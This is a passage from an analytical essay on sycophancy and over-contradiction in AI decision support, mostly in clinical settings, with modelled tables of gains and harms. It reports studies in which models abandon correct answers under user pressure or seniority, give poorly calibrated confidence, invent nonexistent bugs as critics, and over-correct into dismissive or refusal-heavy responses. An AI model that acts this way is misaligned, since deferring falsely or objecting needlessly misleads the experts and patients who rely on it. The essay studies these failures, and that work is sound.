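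The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points. But the model became less likely to change its answer for any reason, and its updating rate fell by 53.7 points for reference notes and by 48.9 points for the same notes in the user's own voice.

That result is one of the worst. The same training improved both rates in the same model on questions about little-known people and things. Training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set and increased it in the other four, all with Qwen3-8B. Updating got worse in 9 of the 12 combinations where yielding fell, sometimes by only about 3 points.

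In the fact-checking case, training on examples of both user pressure and good evidence reduced yielding by 26.4 points and raised updating by 1 to 10 points. Developers who train a model to resist pressure should therefore also include examples of users with good evidence. However, this joint training failed to improve both rates in 7 of the 16 combinations.

Larger commercial models show a similar link. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gave four of them suggestions that contradicted their first answers. Half the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

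Half of the suggestions were false, so Opus 5 was not necessarily wrong to resist them. But it distinguished less between an unsupported opinion and a credible source, with a gap of 6 points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may also have been surer of its first answers than Sonnet 5. Such a difference between models can't explain why instructions against sycophancy, which mentioned only the user, also made individual models less likely to adopt suggestions from trustworthy sources.

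The two tendencies seem to rely on some of the same parts of a model. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each tendency. On one question set, the two groups had 32 to 45 neurons in common, depending on the model. In two small models, Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 of several billion connections, chosen only for their role in sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer right answers from credible sources. Their general abilities hardly changed.

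### Room to reason

The link may depend partly on how much a model can write before it settles on an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions, told them their answers seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, or about 70 words, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

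Lee's rule for whether such a challenge helps uses the model's first accuracy a, the share k of right answers it abandons and the share c of wrong answers it corrects:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers improves its accuracy if its starting accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this limit was 76% and the starting accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped. A model that is right 90% of the time gains only if c is more than nine times k, so a bare "are you sure?" becomes more likely to do harm as models become more accurate.

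Lee also looked for a common cause inside the models. The internal signals that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether it would abandon a right one, but only when replies were short. This suggests that a model cut off before it finishes reasoning has only a general tendency to change its answer, and that some of the trade-off in other studies may come from replies that are too short.

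Testing interventions on models that can't reason before answering may give misleading results. When Lee adjusted the internal signals of Qwen3-4B and made it answer immediately, the model completely stopped abandoning right answers, but it also almost stopped correcting wrong ones.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce sycophancy either. When Beigi and colleagues tested older models, prompting the models to think step by step made sycophancy worse in four of six comparisons. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra steps to rationalise what the user had said.

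### Clinicians who persuade the model

Tests with medical questions show that many models still defer too easily, sometimes for bad reasons. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 308 exam-style cases. Each case came with an answer from a clinician, and the researchers varied only the clinician's rank. GPT-4o switched to a medical student's answer in 2.0% of disagreements and to a specialist's in 12.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%.

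Specialists are right more often than students, so giving some weight to rank is reasonable. But a correct answer from a specialist raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 8.8, while the same answer from a medical student lowered their accuracy by 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively. Both models did slightly worse when the student was right than when the student was wrong.

The drops amount to about 10 and 13 cases out of 308, so random variation between runs could explain part of them. If the effect is real, these models too readily contradict junior clinicians and agree with senior ones. That would be a bad combination because the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled in the experiments with planted errors.

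Arguments influenced GPT-4o much more than rank did. In another test, it answered each case first and then received a disagreeing physician's opinion, sometimes with reasons. The reasons for right answers came from the question set. For wrong answers, the researchers had GPT-4o itself invent plausible reasons beforehand.

| What the physician added | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference (points) |
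|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% | 18.4 |
| Senior rank | 3.8% | 28.3% | 24.5 |
| An argument | 31.2% | 93.5% | 62.3 |
| Senior rank and an argument | 38.7% | 97.8% | 59.1 |

Zhu and colleagues stress the 31.2% and conclude that the models cannot reliably tell valid arguments from invented ones. The last column supports a milder conclusion. GPT-4o was far better at separating right from wrong objections when the objections gave reasons, although it was probably also less sure of its wrong answers, which would make them easier to change. When an argument also invoked rank, both kinds of switch increased, but the difference between them did not improve.

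GPT-4o's stated confidence was little help in spotting its errors. When the clinician gave no argument, the model reported a confidence of about 90 out of 100 in its final answers, whether they were right or wrong. On its own, it was right in only about 71% of cases. The break-even formula requires a calibrated probability that the expert is wrong, and a system that relied on stated confidence like this would object too often.

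Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested nine models on 800 medical questions under more sustained pressure, which increased over three rounds. GPT-4o, the model behind the alerts in the Kenyan clinics, at first answered 98% of the questions correctly. By the third round, it had abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user only kept expressing doubt, and 96% when the user posed as the hospital's chief of medicine.

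The 96% figure depends heavily on the script. When Zhu and colleagues had a senior physician repeat the same objection to GPT-4o ten times, the model changed only 8% of its right answers. The questions differed too, but the gap is so large that no single figure describes how sycophantic the model is.

Xiao and colleagues also trained models to resist pressure, using examples in which a stronger model kept its diagnosis and explained why. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 98% of its correct answers before this training and almost none afterwards. Training on the stronger model's reasoning without the pressure had little effect. The table compares this method with two earlier ones intended to teach a model both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion.

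| Training method | Right answers kept under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues' training for firmness | 99.8% | 59.7% |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 61.4% | 78.4% |
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% |

The firm model scored highest, at 90%, on a measure that combines both abilities. That measure favours firmness because the models had answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at the start. In a clinic, how often the doctor is right when she and the model disagree matters more. If doctors who are right always give valid evidence and doctors who are wrong only apply pressure, these rates imply that the firm model gives more correct answers than the others when the doctor is right in fewer than about 67% of disagreements. Above about 72%, the most yielding model does best.

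### AI critics that invent faults

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer programs, partly on code in which people had planted errors. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

The researchers could adjust how readily the model objected. They had it write many critiques of the same program, scored each by its estimated quality plus a bonus for every passage it flagged, and used the scores to choose among them. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques identified more real bugs but also invented more. In signal detection terms, the bonus moved the threshold for flagging a problem.

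McAleese and colleagues warned that bugs invented by the critic model could mislead programmers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Human reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Programmers can often test an objection by running the code, a quick check of a kind that doctors seldom have.

### How contrarian are current products?

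Companies have made some of their models much less sycophantic. Pandey found that agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5% between two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That drop alone doesn't show whether the newer version also rejects more true beliefs. Not all recent models are hard to sway, either. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the test by Shapira and colleagues.

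Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's own safety tests, includes a related measure. The model was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone. This may be an early sign of over-correction, but the measure covers tone, not whether the model rejects true statements.

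A model that refuses everything can also score well on tests of sycophancy. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient demanded an unnecessary brain scan, antibiotics or opioids. Over ten exchanges, some models never gave in and others always did. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time, and six gave in more than half the time.

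Peng and colleagues counted dismissive or poorly explained refusals separately, so a model could not get full marks just by refusing. But every request went against medical guidelines. The test would also need patients who ask for appropriate treatment to show whether a model refuses too much.

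## An estimate of what more frequent contradiction would cost

Suppose an expert makes 1,000 yes/no decisions and gets 900 of them right. An AI system that checks every decision is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers. It therefore contradicts 90 of her 100 wrong decisions and 90 of her 900 right ones. If she switches her answer after 60% of the correct contradictions and 30% of the incorrect ones, she corrects 54 errors and makes 27 new ones. She ends with 927 right decisions instead of 900.

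Suppose the developer tunes the system to object more readily, so that it contradicts 95 of her errors but also 180 of her right decisions. The 5 extra correct objections lead her to fix 3 more errors, and the 90 extra mistaken ones lead her to abandon 27 more right decisions. The net gain falls from 27 decisions to 3.

All of these numbers are assumptions. The table repeats the calculation for an expert who is more likely to follow false contradictions, and for one who has learned to trust the system less and follows half as many contradictions of either kind. Fractions are averages.

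| System and switch rates (helpful, harmful) | True contradictions | False contradictions | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 60% and 30% | 90 | 90 | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| Tuned, 60% and 30% | 95 | 180 | 57 | 54 | 3 |
| Original, 60% and 45% | 90 | 90 | 54 | 40.5 | 13.5 |
| Tuned, 60% and 45% | 95 | 180 | 57 | 81 | −24 |
| Original, 30% and 15% | 90 | 90 | 27 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
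| Tuned, 30% and 15% | 95 | 180 | 28.5 | 27 | 1.5 |

If the expert discounts the tuned system, she makes 27 harmful switches, no more than she made when she trusted the original system. But her helpful switches fall from 54 to about 27, leaving almost no net gain.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Assuming that tuning doubles the false contradictions is slightly pessimistic. According to signal detection theory, a system with the same ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones would contradict about 161 right decisions, not 180, to catch 95 errors, which would raise the tuned system's gain from 3 decisions to 9. But careless training could increase false contradictions more. In the over-correction test by Beigi and colleagues, small models fine-tuned on examples of disagreement rejected 1.9 to 2.6 times as many right suggestions as the same models prompted to reason step by step.

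*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best match for the switch rates. Working alone, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw a language model's answers, with the passages it cited, and could revise their own. The model contradicted 171 wrong answers with a right one, and the physicians adopted 110 of these corrections (64%). It also contradicted 48 right answers, and the physicians gave up 17 of them (35%).

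The same counts can be used to test the independence assumption. The physicians alone were right 71% of the time and, by these counts, the model was right 87.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, there would have been about 188 true contradictions and 65 false ones. There were only 171 and 48, so the errors overlapped somewhat. The overlap may be larger elsewhere. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors. At that correlation, the original system in the base case would make only 53 contradictions of each kind, and the gain would fall from 27 decisions to 16.

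Dermatologists in another study rarely changed their answers in response to AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions online as benign or malignant. When the AI contradicted them, they corrected 10% of their wrong answers and gave up 14% of their right ones. Their accuracy still rose by about one percentage point, because the AI contradicted more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

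The next table uses measured switch rates in the base case. It includes the rates for the endoscopists, the British general practitioners, and the group of mostly kidney specialists who could list three diagnoses.

| Who received the advice | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate | Gain, original system | Gain, tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians answering skin questions | 64% | 35% | 26 | −3 |
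| Endoscopists | 36% | 29% | 7 | −17 |
| General practitioners | 38% | 34% | 4 | −25 |
| Dermatologists classifying lesions | 10% | 14% | −4 | −16 |
| Physicians listing three diagnoses | 48% | about 6% | 38 | 35 |

With four of the five pairs of rates, the tuned system leaves the expert worse off than having no system would. The exception depends on a single harmful switch and a lenient scoring rule.

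None of these rates applies exactly to another setting. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the harmful switch rate varied with how convincing the evidence looked. Physicians gave up 15 of 23 right answers (65%) when they thought a cited passage supported the model's wrong answer, but only 2 of 25 (8%) when they thought no passage did. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

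The rate at which clinicians accept incorrect AI recommendations can overstate the harm. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a mostly nursing sample accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but some participants might have made the same choice unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares displayed and hidden suggestions, and its results imply that seeing a wrong diagnosis misled about 28% of the physicians who would otherwise have avoided it. That is close to the assumed 30%, but the effect could be due to chance.

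The rates would probably also change if a system contradicted experts more often. In the ear-disease study by Yi and colleagues, where the AI was 95% accurate, clinicians accepted 79% of the recommendations that conflicted with their earlier diagnosis. By contrast, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts. If experts overrode 96% of the tuned system's 275 contradictions and accepted correct ones twice as often as incorrect ones, they would make about six helpful switches and five harmful ones. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) cites evidence that false alerts also slow clinicians' responses to real emergencies, which the calculation leaves out.

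### When the system is more accurate than the expert

AI systems now diagnose written and simulated cases more accurately than most physicians they are compared with. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies, and the AI outscored unaided physicians in all of them. One study used real patients, and an early version of it, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes second opinions on randomly selected patients in a Boston emergency department. In the final version, OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for the physicians.

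Another system, MIRA, works inside a simulated hospital record, where it questions the patient and orders tests. On 311 emergency cases, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

Microsoft's diagnostic system also asks for information step by step. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system diagnosed 80.3% of cases from emergency department records, compared with 46.8% for general physicians. On 304 difficult published cases, the system scored 83.2%, compared with 36.1% for physicians who could consult reference works.

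The table is based on some of these figures, the assumed switch rates of 60% and 30%, and the assumption that errors are independent. As in the base case, tuning halves the share of the expert's errors that the system misses and doubles the share of the expert's correct decisions that it contradicts. Gains are per 1,000 decisions.

| Comparison | Expert right | System right | True and false contradictions | Gain, original system | Gain, tuned system |
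|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (assumed) | 90% | 90% | 90 and 90 | 27 | 3 |
| Better system (assumed) | 90% | 95% | 95 and 45 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| MIRA and specialists | 78.1% | 87.8% | 192 and 95 | 87 | 66 |
| o1 and physicians at triage | 55.3% | 67.1% | 300 and 182 | 125 | 115 |
| Microsoft's system and general physicians | 46.8% | 80.3% | 427 and 92 | 229 | 232 |

The tuned system in the first row and the better system in the second both contradict 95 of the expert's errors. The better system contradicts only 45 right decisions instead of 180, so its gain is 43.5 decisions instead of 3.

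Tuning reduces the gain in every row except the last, where it adds fewer than four right decisions. If h is the expert's accuracy and a is the system's, tuning adds (1 − h)(1 − a)/2 true contradictions per decision and h(1 − a) false ones. Both terms contain the factor (1 − a), so the system's accuracy affects the size of tuning's effect but not whether it helps. With these switch rates and equal stakes, tuning helps only if the expert is wrong more than half the time.

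When physicians are wrong that often, persuading them helps much more than objecting more often. In the last row, raising the helpful switch rate from 60% to 70% would add 43 right decisions. Even with the original gain of 229, the physicians would be right about 70% of the time, well below the system's 80%. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a *JAMA* essay arguing that physicians who oversee a consistently better AI system will make its results worse. The essay also lists exceptions, such as cases with atypical features, where some studies found physicians as good as AI or better.

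Making a model more accurate may also give it some of the firmness that developers try to train. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that more accurate models gave in less often to wrong opinions (a correlation of −0.73). Larger models also gave in less often, so accuracy may not be the cause.

These gains are too uncertain to predict results in a clinic. A case can have many possible diagnoses, so the physician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, but the calculation ignores such disagreements. Most of the tests were simulations, and the cases were often much harder than routine ones. Harder cases lower the physicians' scores and make contradiction look more useful. But the comparisons may understate how well current AI performs, because MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models outperform.

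### A missed cancer against an extra scan

This estimate assumes that a radiologist has cleared 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and that a missed cancer does ten units of harm and an unnecessary scan does one. With the contradictions and switch rates of the base case, the original system's 54 helpful switches prevent 540 units of harm and its 27 harmful switches cause 27, for a net benefit of 513. The tuned system's net benefit is 516. The two systems have the same net benefit when a missed cancer does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, and above that ratio tuning does more good than harm.

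Most groups of cleared patients contain fewer cancers than this. If only 5 of the 1,000 had cancer, the original system would make about 100 false contradictions and 4.5 true ones, and do slightly more harm than good (−3 units). The tuned system would be much worse (−31 units).

In the opposite case, the radiologist suspects cancer and the system disagrees. Switching to the system's answer now spares the patient only a scan if the radiologist was wrong, but misses a cancer if the radiologist was right. With the base-case counts, the original system would do 216 units of net harm and the tuned system 483. Making a system more contrarian in general would therefore lose far more in these cases than the 3 units it gains in the others.

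In the British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system flagged 9.33 women with cancer per 1,000 screened, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader. These figures imply about five extra false flags for each additional cancer detected. At ten units per cancer, the benefit outweighs the harm of the false flags, even before other readers dismiss some of them.

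### The time each contradiction takes

Estimates of the time an alert takes vary about twentyfold, partly because they measure different things. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large American health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-up alerts, or 5 seconds each. Staff must have dismissed most of them almost unread. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians took 50 to 53 seconds to complete an alert and 52 to 67 seconds to postpone one, so postponing saved no time. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked primary care physicians for five minutes after they opened an alert. They spent an average of 106 seconds on the alert and the patient's record.

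At 5 seconds each, the original system's 180 contradictions in the base case take 15 minutes, and the tuned system's 275 take 23. At 106 seconds each, they take 5.3 and 8.1 hours, or about 12 minutes for each right decision gained with the original system and 2.7 hours with the tuned one. A radiologist might well accept 12 minutes of extra work to avoid a missed cancer, but 2.7 hours is hard to justify for a routine prescription.

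More frequent contradiction does more harm when staff can't follow up every alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes a hospital where warnings about possible sepsis go to a physician assistant who can check only a limited number of patients per shift. Suppose an expert has time to consider only 100 contradictions per 1,000 decisions and takes them in the order they arrive. Half of the original system's contradictions are true, so considering 100 of them gains 15 right decisions. Only about 35% of the tuned system's contradictions are true, so the expert spends more of that limited time on false ones and gains only 1 right decision.

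### The cost of silence

Objecting too rarely leaves errors uncorrected. In the table, only the original system's cutoff for objecting changes, while its ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones stays the same. The last column assumes that an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a harmful switch, as in the cancer example.

| Errors contradicted (of 100) | Right decisions contradicted (of 900) | Gain, equal stakes | Gain, errors ten times as harmful |
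|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 161 | 9 | 522 |
| 90 | 90 | 27 | 513 |
| 76 | 28 | 37 | 445 |
| 30 | 1 | 18 | 180 |

With equal stakes, the third setting is the best possible, so even the original system objects too readily. But the most cautious setting loses half of the gain from moving to the third. It leaves 70 errors unchallenged, 42 of which the expert would have corrected if the system had objected. If errors are ten times as harmful, the best setting is close to the first, and excessive caution loses about 340 units.

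A good enough system can suppress many false alarms while silencing few genuine ones. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, studied alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. In their data, 71% of the alarms were false. Their program could suppress 74.8% of the false alarms while silencing 1.5% of the genuine ones. Per 1,000 alarms, it would spare staff about 531 false alarms and silence about 4 genuine ones, and the share of genuine alarms among the remaining alarms would rise from 29% to 61%.

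Whether four silenced alarms are acceptable depends on how soon someone would notice the rhythm without an alarm. Syed and Yasaei also wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. Their method met this standard on the official test data, but when they calibrated it on held-out data, it met the standard in only 1 of 15 runs. A low rate of wrongly silenced alarms in one test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate at another hospital.

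### Which inputs matter most

The last table changes one input of the base case at a time. The ranges are judgements informed by the studies above. Gains are measured in right decisions, except in the first row, where the unit is the smaller of the two harms.

| Input and its base value | Range | Gain, original system | Gain, tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a helpful switch relative to the harm of a harmful one (1) | 0.1 to 10 | −216 to 513 | −483 to 516 |
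| Expert's accuracy (90%) | 95% to 80% | −1.5 to 84 | −28.5 to 66 |
| False contradictions (90, or 180 after tuning) | Double to half | 0 to 40.5 | −51 to 30 |
| Harmful switch rate (30%) | 50% to 6% | 9 to 49 | −33 to 46 |
| Helpful switch rate (60%) | 10% to 80% | −18 to 45 | −44.5 to 22 |
| Attention per contradiction, as a share of a helpful switch (0) | 5% to 0 | 18 to 27 | −11 to 3 |

The estimate depends most on the relative stakes, then on how often the expert is wrong. When the stakes are equal, an expert who is right 95% of the time gains nothing from the original system, while one who is right 80% of the time gains 84 decisions. The two switch rates and the number of false contradictions matter about equally. In practice, the two switch rates tend to rise and fall together.

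Hospitals can estimate some of these inputs from past cases with known outcomes, including how often experts err and how often the system would have contradicted them when they were right. For the British mammography study by Warren and colleagues, the developer similarly used 10,000 past cases from each screening centre to choose a cutoff that suited the centre's recall rate. The harmful switch rate is harder to estimate because ordinary records seldom include it, and the estimate of it closest to the base case, from Chanda and colleagues, rests on only 48 false contradictions.
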